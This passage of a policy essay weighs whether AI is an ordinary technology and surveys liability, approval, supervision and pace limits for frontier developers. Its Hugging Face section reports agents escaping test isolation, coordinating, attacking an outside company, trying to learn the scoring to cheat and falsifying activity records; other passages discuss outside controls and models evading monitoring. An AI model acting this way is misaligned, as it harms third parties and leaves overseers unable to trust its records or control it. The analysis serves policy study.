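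A public alternative could give people a cheaper or more trustworthy service, but it would do little to reduce catastrophic risk. Fried and Reiter observe that if only one or two companies have guardians, the others will rush to take the profitable opportunities those companies give up. The same would happen with a careful public laboratory, because private developers could still build dangerous models. If the government took over the whole industry, it would avoid this problem at home but not abroad. It would also be supervising itself, as the Soviet government did, unless the legislature created a regulator that ministers could not overrule.

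Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Trump administration officials have discussed taking stakes in the major AI companies, and that Altman has suggested OpenAI could give the government shares voluntarily. Government stakes would let taxpayers share in the profits, which seems fair if they also share the risk. But the government would lose money whenever one of its own regulators delayed a model, and would have more reason to favour the companies it partly owned over their competitors.

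## The case that AI is an ordinary technology

Step 3 of the special-case argument is the prediction that frontier AI will do kinds of harm that general law cannot handle. If that prediction is wrong, a developer that rushes a release is no more alarming than a careless company in any other fast-growing industry. The best-known case against this prediction is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

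### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, as they do electricity and the internet, and they expect its capabilities to keep increasing. But they argue that a new capability can't change society by itself. A company has to build a product around it, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations have to change how they work. Electric motors did little for American productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

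AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal checks but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It had learned to base its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

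If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have time to find and correct most mistakes, which is one of the conditions that make general law sufficient. They do not claim that the condition on external costs holds. They list industries, including meatpacking, mining and aviation, in which companies neglected safety while others bore the cost, until regulation made the companies pay for it. A technology can therefore be "normal" and still be unsuited to ordinary market supply, as electricity is, with its wiring codes and inspectors. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI needs rules, but not that it needs more drastic ones than earlier technologies did.

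Narayanan and Kapoor also think a race to the bottom on safety is less of a threat than it seems. Among four self-driving car companies, Waymo was the most careful and has done best. Cruise took more risks and fell behind, partly because it lost its licence. But four companies are not much evidence, and car crashes are easier to trace to a company than some harms from frontier AI would be. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently, because its harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators acted slowly.

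### Control that does not depend on the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think that training models to refuse harmful requests can never be the main defence against misuse. When a customer asks for a persuasive email, the model has no information showing whether the customer is a marketer or a fraudster. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training protect people from fraudulent emails whether or not a model wrote them.

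Narayanan and Kapoor would use techniques from older kinds of engineering to control AI systems that act on their own. Under the principle of "least privilege", for example, a company that uses an AI agent to book travel would let it spend the travel budget but not see the payroll. Auditors would check the agent before and during use, and an automatic circuit breaker would stop it if it did something unusual. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that controlling AI without aligning it does not even seem particularly hard.

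This is why Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a badly designed AI will seize power. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. An AI might behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help.

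### Thompson's doubt

The American journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of this. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he agrees that new technologies normally create bubbles, monopolies and a period of safety chaos before regulation catches up. He also notes that, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

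But Thompson asks what would happen if AI began to build better AI, which then built even better AI. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and so has a financial interest in the subject, puts the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60%. Cars changed the world, Thompson writes, but they did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. He concludes that AI is abnormal, and can see why a government that agreed would stop companies from selling products it considered too dangerous.

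Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They concede that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, since criminals do not have to wait for hospitals and factories to reorganise. The risk then depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand successful attacks. They also complain that Thompson never specifies which restrictions he wants.

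### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make a government's intervention extraordinary:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that someone expects but nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse.
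- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or executive order.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary pre-release testing mild and export controls on chips modest. They are more worried by the US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

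The approval of new medicines is precautionary, but legislatures created it, and it burdens the company whose product would do the harm. It is therefore a strict but fairly ordinary intervention. An act of Congress requiring developers to test whether their models could help with biological weapons would also be precautionary, and it would burden developers because of what terrorists might do, but it would not bypass normal government. The three marks are therefore a stronger objection to government by executive order than to strict rules as such.

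Kapoor and Narayanan also give examples of governments overreacting. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a criminal. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the export restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

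### Why restricting access is brittle

The effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has partly worked because a bomb needs enriched uranium or another material that is very hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no such bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and they estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best.

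This understates how hard it is to train a frontier model, because the necessary chips come from very few suppliers. But controlling chips mainly affects who gets a capability first. Once a developer publishes the weights of a model with that capability, anyone with enough computing power can run it.

If restrictions gain only a few months, a government that wants a longer delay will have to keep adding restrictions. It might ban the publication of model weights, then require approval for every release, and eventually stop researchers from moving abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. They also warn that a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat all of these restrictions. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that the resulting shock would be more sudden because the restrictions had held it back.

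AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the writer and doctor Scott Alexander and his colleagues, replies that few people want restrictions of this kind. Most serious proposals exempt open models and focus on the largest companies, which will probably reach dangerous capabilities first. Alexander and his colleagues also doubt that spreading AI widely makes governments better at responding to surprises. For example, a government trying to cut off a terrorist group's money would find this easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

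### What resilience would involve

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their products automatically and released fixes faster, and governments did not ration computers.

Some of the automatic tools were already far better than people at finding flaws. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program many unexpected inputs until something breaks. Anyone, including criminals, could download these tools, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. The transition was still painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

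For AI, resilience would mean paying experts to attack the computers of schools, hospitals and power grids, then fixing the weaknesses they find. Companies that make DNA to order would screen requests for dangerous sequences, and governments would track hazardous materials. Trusted scientists would try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find out which safeguards fail. Most of this would be useful even if AI stopped improving, because criminals already attack hospitals' computers and diseases already spread.

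Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to build resilience. It needs money from legislatures and cooperation between many agencies, which the US federal government is not very good at. Putting the burden on a few AI companies by executive order is politically easier. This is a serious difficulty for their proposal, because if Congress does not fund protection for rural hospitals before attackers get better models, those hospitals will remain vulnerable even if resilience is the better policy in principle.

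Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. A hospital can often install a software patch within days, but developing a vaccine takes months and giving it to most of the world takes years. Restrictions that gain a few months are therefore more valuable when defenders can use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this argument for pre-release testing, which they say could give defenders longer to prepare.

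### Alexander's rebuttal

Alexander and his colleagues, writing in 2025 before the exchange with Thompson, agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about many policies, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection, but expect AI to improve much faster.

Critics say Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones today. The critics cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such surveys often count harmless tasks like transcribing notes. In another survey, only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one percentage point more than the year before.

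These figures are now old. Alexander and his colleagues suggest that the simplest measure of AI's importance may be what people pay for it. Anthropic's growth shows that AI is spreading fast by that measure, but the company's revenue in the 12 months to September equals only about 0.1% of American GDP. Both sides can find support in its accounts because one is describing how fast revenue is growing and the other how large it is.

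Alexander and his colleagues are less concerned with how quickly hospitals and factories adopt AI than with how AI developers use it. Developers are expert users and face little regulation, so little stops them from using each model to build the next. The group expected this to produce a self-reinforcing cycle within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a more capable model would still have to wait for real-world processes such as drug trials. But they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself. The recent speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is some evidence of movement in that direction.

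The two sides also disagree about how capable AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander and his colleagues see no reason why AI's limit should be the current level of the best people. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique from May 2026, reports that language models already forecast better than the typical member of the public. One research institute projected that they would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. The critique also cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in debates when it had personal information about them. Both predictions look weaker than they did in 2025, although winning a debate is easier than persuading someone to act against their interests, and the models were projected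 only to match the best forecasters.

Alexander and his colleagues compare controlling AI to guarding against spies. Good passwords will stop an ordinary thief but not a determined intelligence service. Intelligence services also take care to employ loyal people, because no security system is good enough to make loyalty irrelevant. Similarly, the group thinks outside controls may work while AI is about as capable as people, but not once it is far more capable. This is a good reason to work on alignment, but it does not show that outside controls are failing now. The group itself considers them valuable for buying time.

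### A denial that leads to firmer rules

Robert Armstrong also denies that AI is special, but reaches a very different conclusion in the Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies* (2026). He argues that AI companies will maximise shareholders' returns up to the limits of the law, and that when profit conflicts with a company's stated principles, profit "will win every time". He does not regret this, because he thinks the pursuit of profit has made people free and prosperous. But he concludes that citizens cannot leave dangerous decisions to the companies' consciences.

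Armstrong believes investors would replace a chief executive who was too cautious. He accepts that Amodei sincerely worries about AI's dangers, but considers this irrelevant to what Anthropic will do. Anthropic's costly refusal to give the Defense Department what it wanted suggests that this claim is too strong. Anthropic's founders also hold most of the votes, so shareholders could not simply dismiss them.

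Armstrong wants separate rules for physical, digital, psychological and financial harms instead of one large AI law. He would also draw on the law on explosives. In the United States, a company that uses explosives is generally strictly liable, which means it must pay for the damage they do to neighbours however careful it was. Under the usual rule of negligence, the people harmed would have to prove that the company was careless, which is hard when only the company knows how it tested its product.

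Armstrong compares AI to explosives, which are very different from chairs and can be sold or used only by people the government licenses. When he denies that AI is different, he means that people have dealt with dangerous products before, so they need not accept that AI is too complicated for them to regulate. He rejects the special-case argument's claim that AI is unprecedented but accepts something close to step 5.

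Another advantage of strict liability is that the government doesn't have to predict what AI will do. The developer, which usually knows most about its model, has to estimate the danger and decide which precautions are worth paying for. But no developer could pay the damages from a global catastrophe, so Armstrong's remedy is better suited to a faulty medical chatbot than to a pandemic.

Narayanan and Kapoor might object to making developers pay for other people's misuse, but their position still allows for many rules. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that their argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes. A lawmaker could therefore accept their argument and still vote to let victims of deepfakes sue.

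### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on the model's ability to find flaws in software and to exploit known flaws, for instance to take control of a computer.

Epoch AI measured the second skill by combining the results of about 15 tests into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausibly between three and 13), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equally good because they were looking at tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

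The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws across 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic was giving selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so earlier models might have found many of these flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

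Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that Mythos Preview continued a trend. Britain's AI Security Institute also called it a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Defenders got the model first and used it to repair their software, much as they had used fuzzers before. Epoch AI's review contains no evidence that society was helpless.

But the comparison with fuzzers fits only half of the evidence, because fuzzers find flaws, whereas Mythos Preview improved most clearly at exploiting them. That skill helps defenders check whether a flaw is real, but attackers need it to do any damage. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. That supports Thompson's worry about the speed of change. It also supports spending on resilience, since hospitals with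 the fewest IT staff are the least able to speed up repairs.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had turned down some of their safeguards for the purpose. It meant to isolate the AI agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. METR published a report on the incident by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test so that they could cheat.

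Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they examined. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that the models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks and attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

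The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to read more than a thousand very long records, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked some of the agents' activity. OpenAI did not pay them, but it provided computing credits and could remove confidential details from the report. These limits affect the exact numbers more than the main finding, because OpenAI confirms that its models broke into another company's systems.

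Supporters of the view that AI is an ordinary technology can point out that OpenAI's containment failure was a familiar kind of engineering mistake. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over the world, and their activity fell sharply within a week. OpenAI has since changed how it trains its frontier models. The incident also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice not to rely on a model's good intentions.

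The attack is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks arise when people deploy it rather than during development. It affected Hugging Face, an outside company, and the model most responsible was not on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a system to prove reliable in less important settings before anyone trusts it in more important ones. This test was supposed to be such a setting, but it was not isolated enough to protect other companies. And if agents can falsify their records, auditors who depend on those records may miss the danger. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and feared it might be the last.

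A law on how developers must contain such tests would not be very extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's own standards. Somebody has already suffered the harm, and the developer would be directly responsible if it happened again. The law would have none of the three marks if a legislature passed it in the usual way.

### Acting before the evidence is in

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to most inventions. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it, so changing course is slow and expensive. When city governments understood the harm cars were doing, for example, people already lived in suburbs where they needed a car.

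If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments will have years to respond once they know something about its effects. If Alexander and his colleagues are right, governments may have only months. People who disagree about how fast AI will spread therefore also tend to disagree about how long to wait for evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. Their example of such a risk is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements then removed the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, because nobody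 expects to settle its probability by measuring more carefully.

Alexander and his colleagues doubt that the distinction holds. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, and two skilled groups gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed by a factor of ten. They also compare the argument to the early weeks of Covid-19, when some people treated uncertainty as safety and dismissed a pandemic as speculative because nobody had yet proved that the virus would spread as easily outside China.

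The law places the burden of proof differently for different products. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, while a government that wants to ban a book must justify the ban. AI has something in common with each, so both sides have a point. The case for making developers prove safety is stronger for a model that might help someone make a pathogen than for one that might write an offensive poem, because a pandemic would kill people who never agreed to the risk.

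The cost of the precaution also matters. Suppose that delaying a model by three months would cost its users $40 billion, and that a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.2 percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could reasonably support the delay, but someone who thinks it is 0.1% could not, because even removing the danger completely would be worth only $20 billion. Spending $2 billion on screening DNA orders would need to lower the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, so both might support that.

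Narayanan and Kapoor would object that estimates of AI risk are personal judgments that often differ by a factor of ten or more. The example partly supports them, since the case for the delay depends on such a difference. Jones's simulations of spending on AI safety had the same weakness. But the smaller precaution is worthwhile over a much wider range of estimates, so uncertainty about the risk is a poor reason to neglect it.

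A needless restriction can do lasting damage. Users lose the benefits of better models, and small developers may close because they cannot afford to comply. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that such restrictions would give a few companies and the government more control over AI, which they might not want to give up later. Bad rules can be reversed, as the early limits on encryption were, but that took years of fighting the government. Some harms from failing to act can also be undone, as when a developer withdraws a faulty chatbot and compensates its customers, but nobody can undo a pandemic or recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

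## Forms of special treatment and how the law draws the line

Step 4 of the special-case argument claims that some workable alternative would leave people better off than contract and liability law alone. One good measure is enough to support this claim, but a measure aimed only at frontier AI needs a rule about which developers it covers. By late 2026, California, New York and the European Union had each written such a rule.

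### Who counts as a frontier developer

All three count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, but may discover the model's abilities only afterwards. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one must publish basic facts about it, report critical safety incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer", whose revenue together with its affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

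New York's RAISE Act now has the same two tests. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the first version had fines ten times as high and defined large developers by computing power. The EU has a lower computing threshold and no revenue test. The European Commission (2025) presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer can contest this by showing that the model's abilities are not dangerous, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

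| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over 10<sup>25</sup>, or by designation |
| Revenue test for the strictest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
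| Regulators can enforce it from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

Suppose a company called Larch earns $450 million a year, spends $2 billion of investors' money on research, and trains a model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In the EU, Larch must assess the model's risks, test it for dangerous abilities, secure it and report serious incidents, unless it persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. Under California and New York law, Larch does not count as a frontier developer.

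Larch then improves the model with another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of reinforcement learning. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which makes Larch a frontier developer in both states, but not a large one. It must now report incidents, although the fines in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply only to large developers. A company with $100 million in revenue later buys Larch. Their combined revenue last year was $550 million, which makes Larch a large developer, so it must publish a safety framework.

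Larch's model is no more dangerous after the purchase than before. Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford to comply, but a poor guide to danger. A laboratory that spent $5 billion before selling anything would escape the strictest American duties, though it might be in as much of a hurry as one with sales. In June, Anthropic proposed a better test, which would have covered Larch from the start. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

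Computing power is an imperfect guide too. Digital Magazin's *Neu* reports an estimate of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for Meta's model Llama 3 405B, which is above the European line and below the American one. It also notes that an efficient design can produce more dangerous abilities with less computing. Californian officials must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027. Anthropic wants capability tests to eventually replace computing thresholds.

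Legislators also have to decide which events a law covers. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face may not have been a critical safety incident under California's law, because it injured nobody and did little damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents falsified records, and lawyers could argue about whether that met the standard. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports a complaint by the European politician Brando Benifei that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post.

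A duty to report near misses like this one would be a small burden on developers, and general law seldom requires such reports. The duty would probably satisfy step 4 on its own if developers obeyed it, but American fines give them little reason to do so. At Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to September, $1 million is about 15 minutes of sales, while 3% of that revenue is about $1 billion.

### Strict liability, as for explosives

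Governments learn about dangers through reporting rules, but these rules don't directly reduce the dangers. Stronger measures have precedents in other industries, and each mainly corrects a different weakness in how markets ordinarily supply goods.

| Form of treatment | Industry | Problem it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Explosives | The costs fall on outsiders |
| Pooled liability | Insurance | The company responsible cannot pay |
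| Approval before release | Aircraft and medicines | Nobody can undo the mistake afterwards |
| Supervisors inside the company | Banks | Outsiders learn of the mistake too late |
| Limits on pace or access | Nuclear materials | Danger grows faster than people can respond |

Armstrong proposes treating AI companies like users of explosives, which would make a developer pay for the harm its model does to outsiders even if the developer was careful. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution, and its model still does $300 million of harm to outsiders each year while earning $200 million in profit. Under the usual rule of negligence, the developer owes nothing and can keep selling the model. Under strict liability, it would lose $100 million a year and would have to redesign the model or withdraw it. But if users gain much more from the model than they pay for it, strict liability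 could drive out a model whose total benefits exceed its harm.

Amodei prefers a negligence standard. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says AI companies should pay for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. He does not think liability alone is enough. The RAISE Act similarly leaves people's existing rights to sue in place, but gives them no new right to sue over a violation of the act itself.

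Neither rule deters much when the harm exceeds everything the company owns. Anthropic's entire value on its first day of trading would cover less than 9% of the cost of a $20 trillion catastrophe. The American law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If an accident did $5 million of damage but had one chance in 10,000 of becoming a $20 trillion catastrophe, the extra damages would be $2 billion. A large developer could pay that, so it would have a reason to take care long before a catastrophe.

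Weil's idea might suit a case like the Hugging Face attack, but a court would have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. If experts disagreed by a factor of ten in each direction, the damages could be $200 million or $20 billion.

### Pooled liability, as among insurers

When an American insurance company fails, other insurers in the state pay its customers' claims, up to a limit, through a guaranty fund that the law requires them to join. Owners of American nuclear reactors have a similar arrangement for accidents that cost more than one owner's insurance covers. A pool for AI developers would help pay victims even if the company responsible were bankrupt.

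It could also give developers a reason to watch one another. The $1 trillion developer in the earlier example refused to spend $10 billion on halving a 1% chance of catastrophe, because the precaution was worth only $5 billion to it. Suppose five such developers were each liable, up to everything they owned, for a catastrophe caused by any of them. The precaution would then be worth $25 billion to the group, so the other four would gain by insisting on it or helping to pay for it.

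The pool would still contain only $5 trillion, a quarter of the damage. It would also make careful developers pay for reckless ones, which is unfair, and if everyone contributed the same amount, reckless developers might become less careful. Insurers can base contributions on sales, but sales are a poor guide to how likely a model is to cause a disaster. Developers that inspect one another would also learn trade secrets and might use their meetings to fix prices. Pooled liability therefore works best for accidents that one developer could not pay for but the industry could, such as a $500 billion cyberattack.

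### Approval before release, as for aircraft and medicines

Liability, pooled or not, mostly operates after an accident, whereas regulators of aircraft and medicines look for faults while the maker can still correct them. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for AI rules modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Until then, Anthropic had supported laws that only required developers to disclose more, because nobody knew precisely which risks to test for. After Mythos Preview, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

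Amodei proposed compulsory tests by a government agency or approved private evaluators in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could bring about the other three dangers sooner. The government could block a model with unacceptable risks or withdraw it from sale. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights and report serious accidents in these areas. Ordinary law would still cover failures such as a chatbot misreading an invoice, which fits the conclusion that only some of a model's uses need special rules.

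Comparing AI to aviation is optimistic, because engineers understand why wings break and learn from thousands of flights a day. AI evaluators have much less experience, and some models can detect when they are being tested. An approval process for AI would also have to finish within weeks, so it would probably miss dangers that take longer to find. Amodei complains in the same essay that a new medicine typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and any AI model would be long out of date by then.

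Approval before release also comes too late for dangers that arise during development, as in the Hugging Face attack. Aircraft regulators usually avoid this problem because they can assume that a plane is harmless until someone flies it.

### The June order and the export controls

The United States came close to an approval system that summer without legislation. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create compulsory licensing. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have required licences without authority from a statute.

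Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform hacking tasks. The department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, and reportedly gave it as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

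Anthropic said that other companies' models could already do what the researchers had shown, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government did not publicly identify a specific threat. It lifted the controls after 19 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

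OpenAI soon faced a milder restriction. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a general launch around 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just shut down a competitor's product. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June.

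The government reportedly finished the framework in August but refused to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. An aircraft maker, by contrast, can read the safety standards before it designs a plane.

The Atlantic Council's article recommends a process closer to aviation's. The Commerce Department would publish the criteria for restricting a model, and Congress would then write them into law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that already tests models, would assess the danger. Before ordering an emergency shutdown, the government would have to find in writing that the model was causing broad, continuing harm. It would also have to tell Congress within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

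Officials can publish criteria without revealing every test. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that export rules for encryption long stated the key length at which they applied, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The episode did show that a government can withdraw a model within hours, which would be valuable in a real emergency. But a requirement to show "continuing harm" might prevent officials from acting before the first attack, so Congress should probably also allow a short suspension when a danger is imminent and well documented.

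### Supervisors inside the company, as in banks

The largest banks have government examiners working in their offices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites these examiners as a precedent for the outside evaluators he proposes for AI developers. The evaluators would check whether a developer kept its safety promises, report incidents, and study how it trained its models as well as the finished models. An evaluator with an employee's access might have noticed OpenAI's agents exchanging messages before the agents attacked another company.

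OpenAI, like Anthropic, has promised to accept such evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But when an evaluator finds a problem, someone still needs the power to make the company fix it. Supervisors had identified several of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not acted forcefully enough.

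The evaluators' independence also depends on who pays them, as Karpf argued. New York has adopted part of the solution used for banks. Its RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers, and charges large developers for the office's costs. But the office mainly receives reports and has no examiners inside the companies.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is weaker than bank supervision. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

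1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

Three of these layers are inside the company. The accord names no common auditor and no standard testing method, according to Business Standard, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality. It also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

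The accord may still have some force. After the events of June, a developer has a strong reason to keep the government's goodwill. California also forbids frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it could break state law, though the fine would be small.

The EU has similar layers with stronger enforcement. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers following the code must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks that it is effective. They must also give these people enough staff, money and computing power. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and since 2 August the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models,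 impose fines and order a developer to withdraw a model.

### Limits on pace and access, as for nuclear materials

Governments decide who may hold enriched uranium, and inspectors check how much they have. In his June essay, Amodei thought that the most powerful AI might one day need rules this strict, but that it was too early to write them. By September he had changed his mind about speed. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over computers across the whole internet.

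In November Amodei published five principles for legislation, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out in detail:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Agencies or licensed evaluators test the models, and regulators can block their release, training or internal use.
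3. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model may not help to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. An agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators can block a model that passes a capability threshold if its safety has not kept up.

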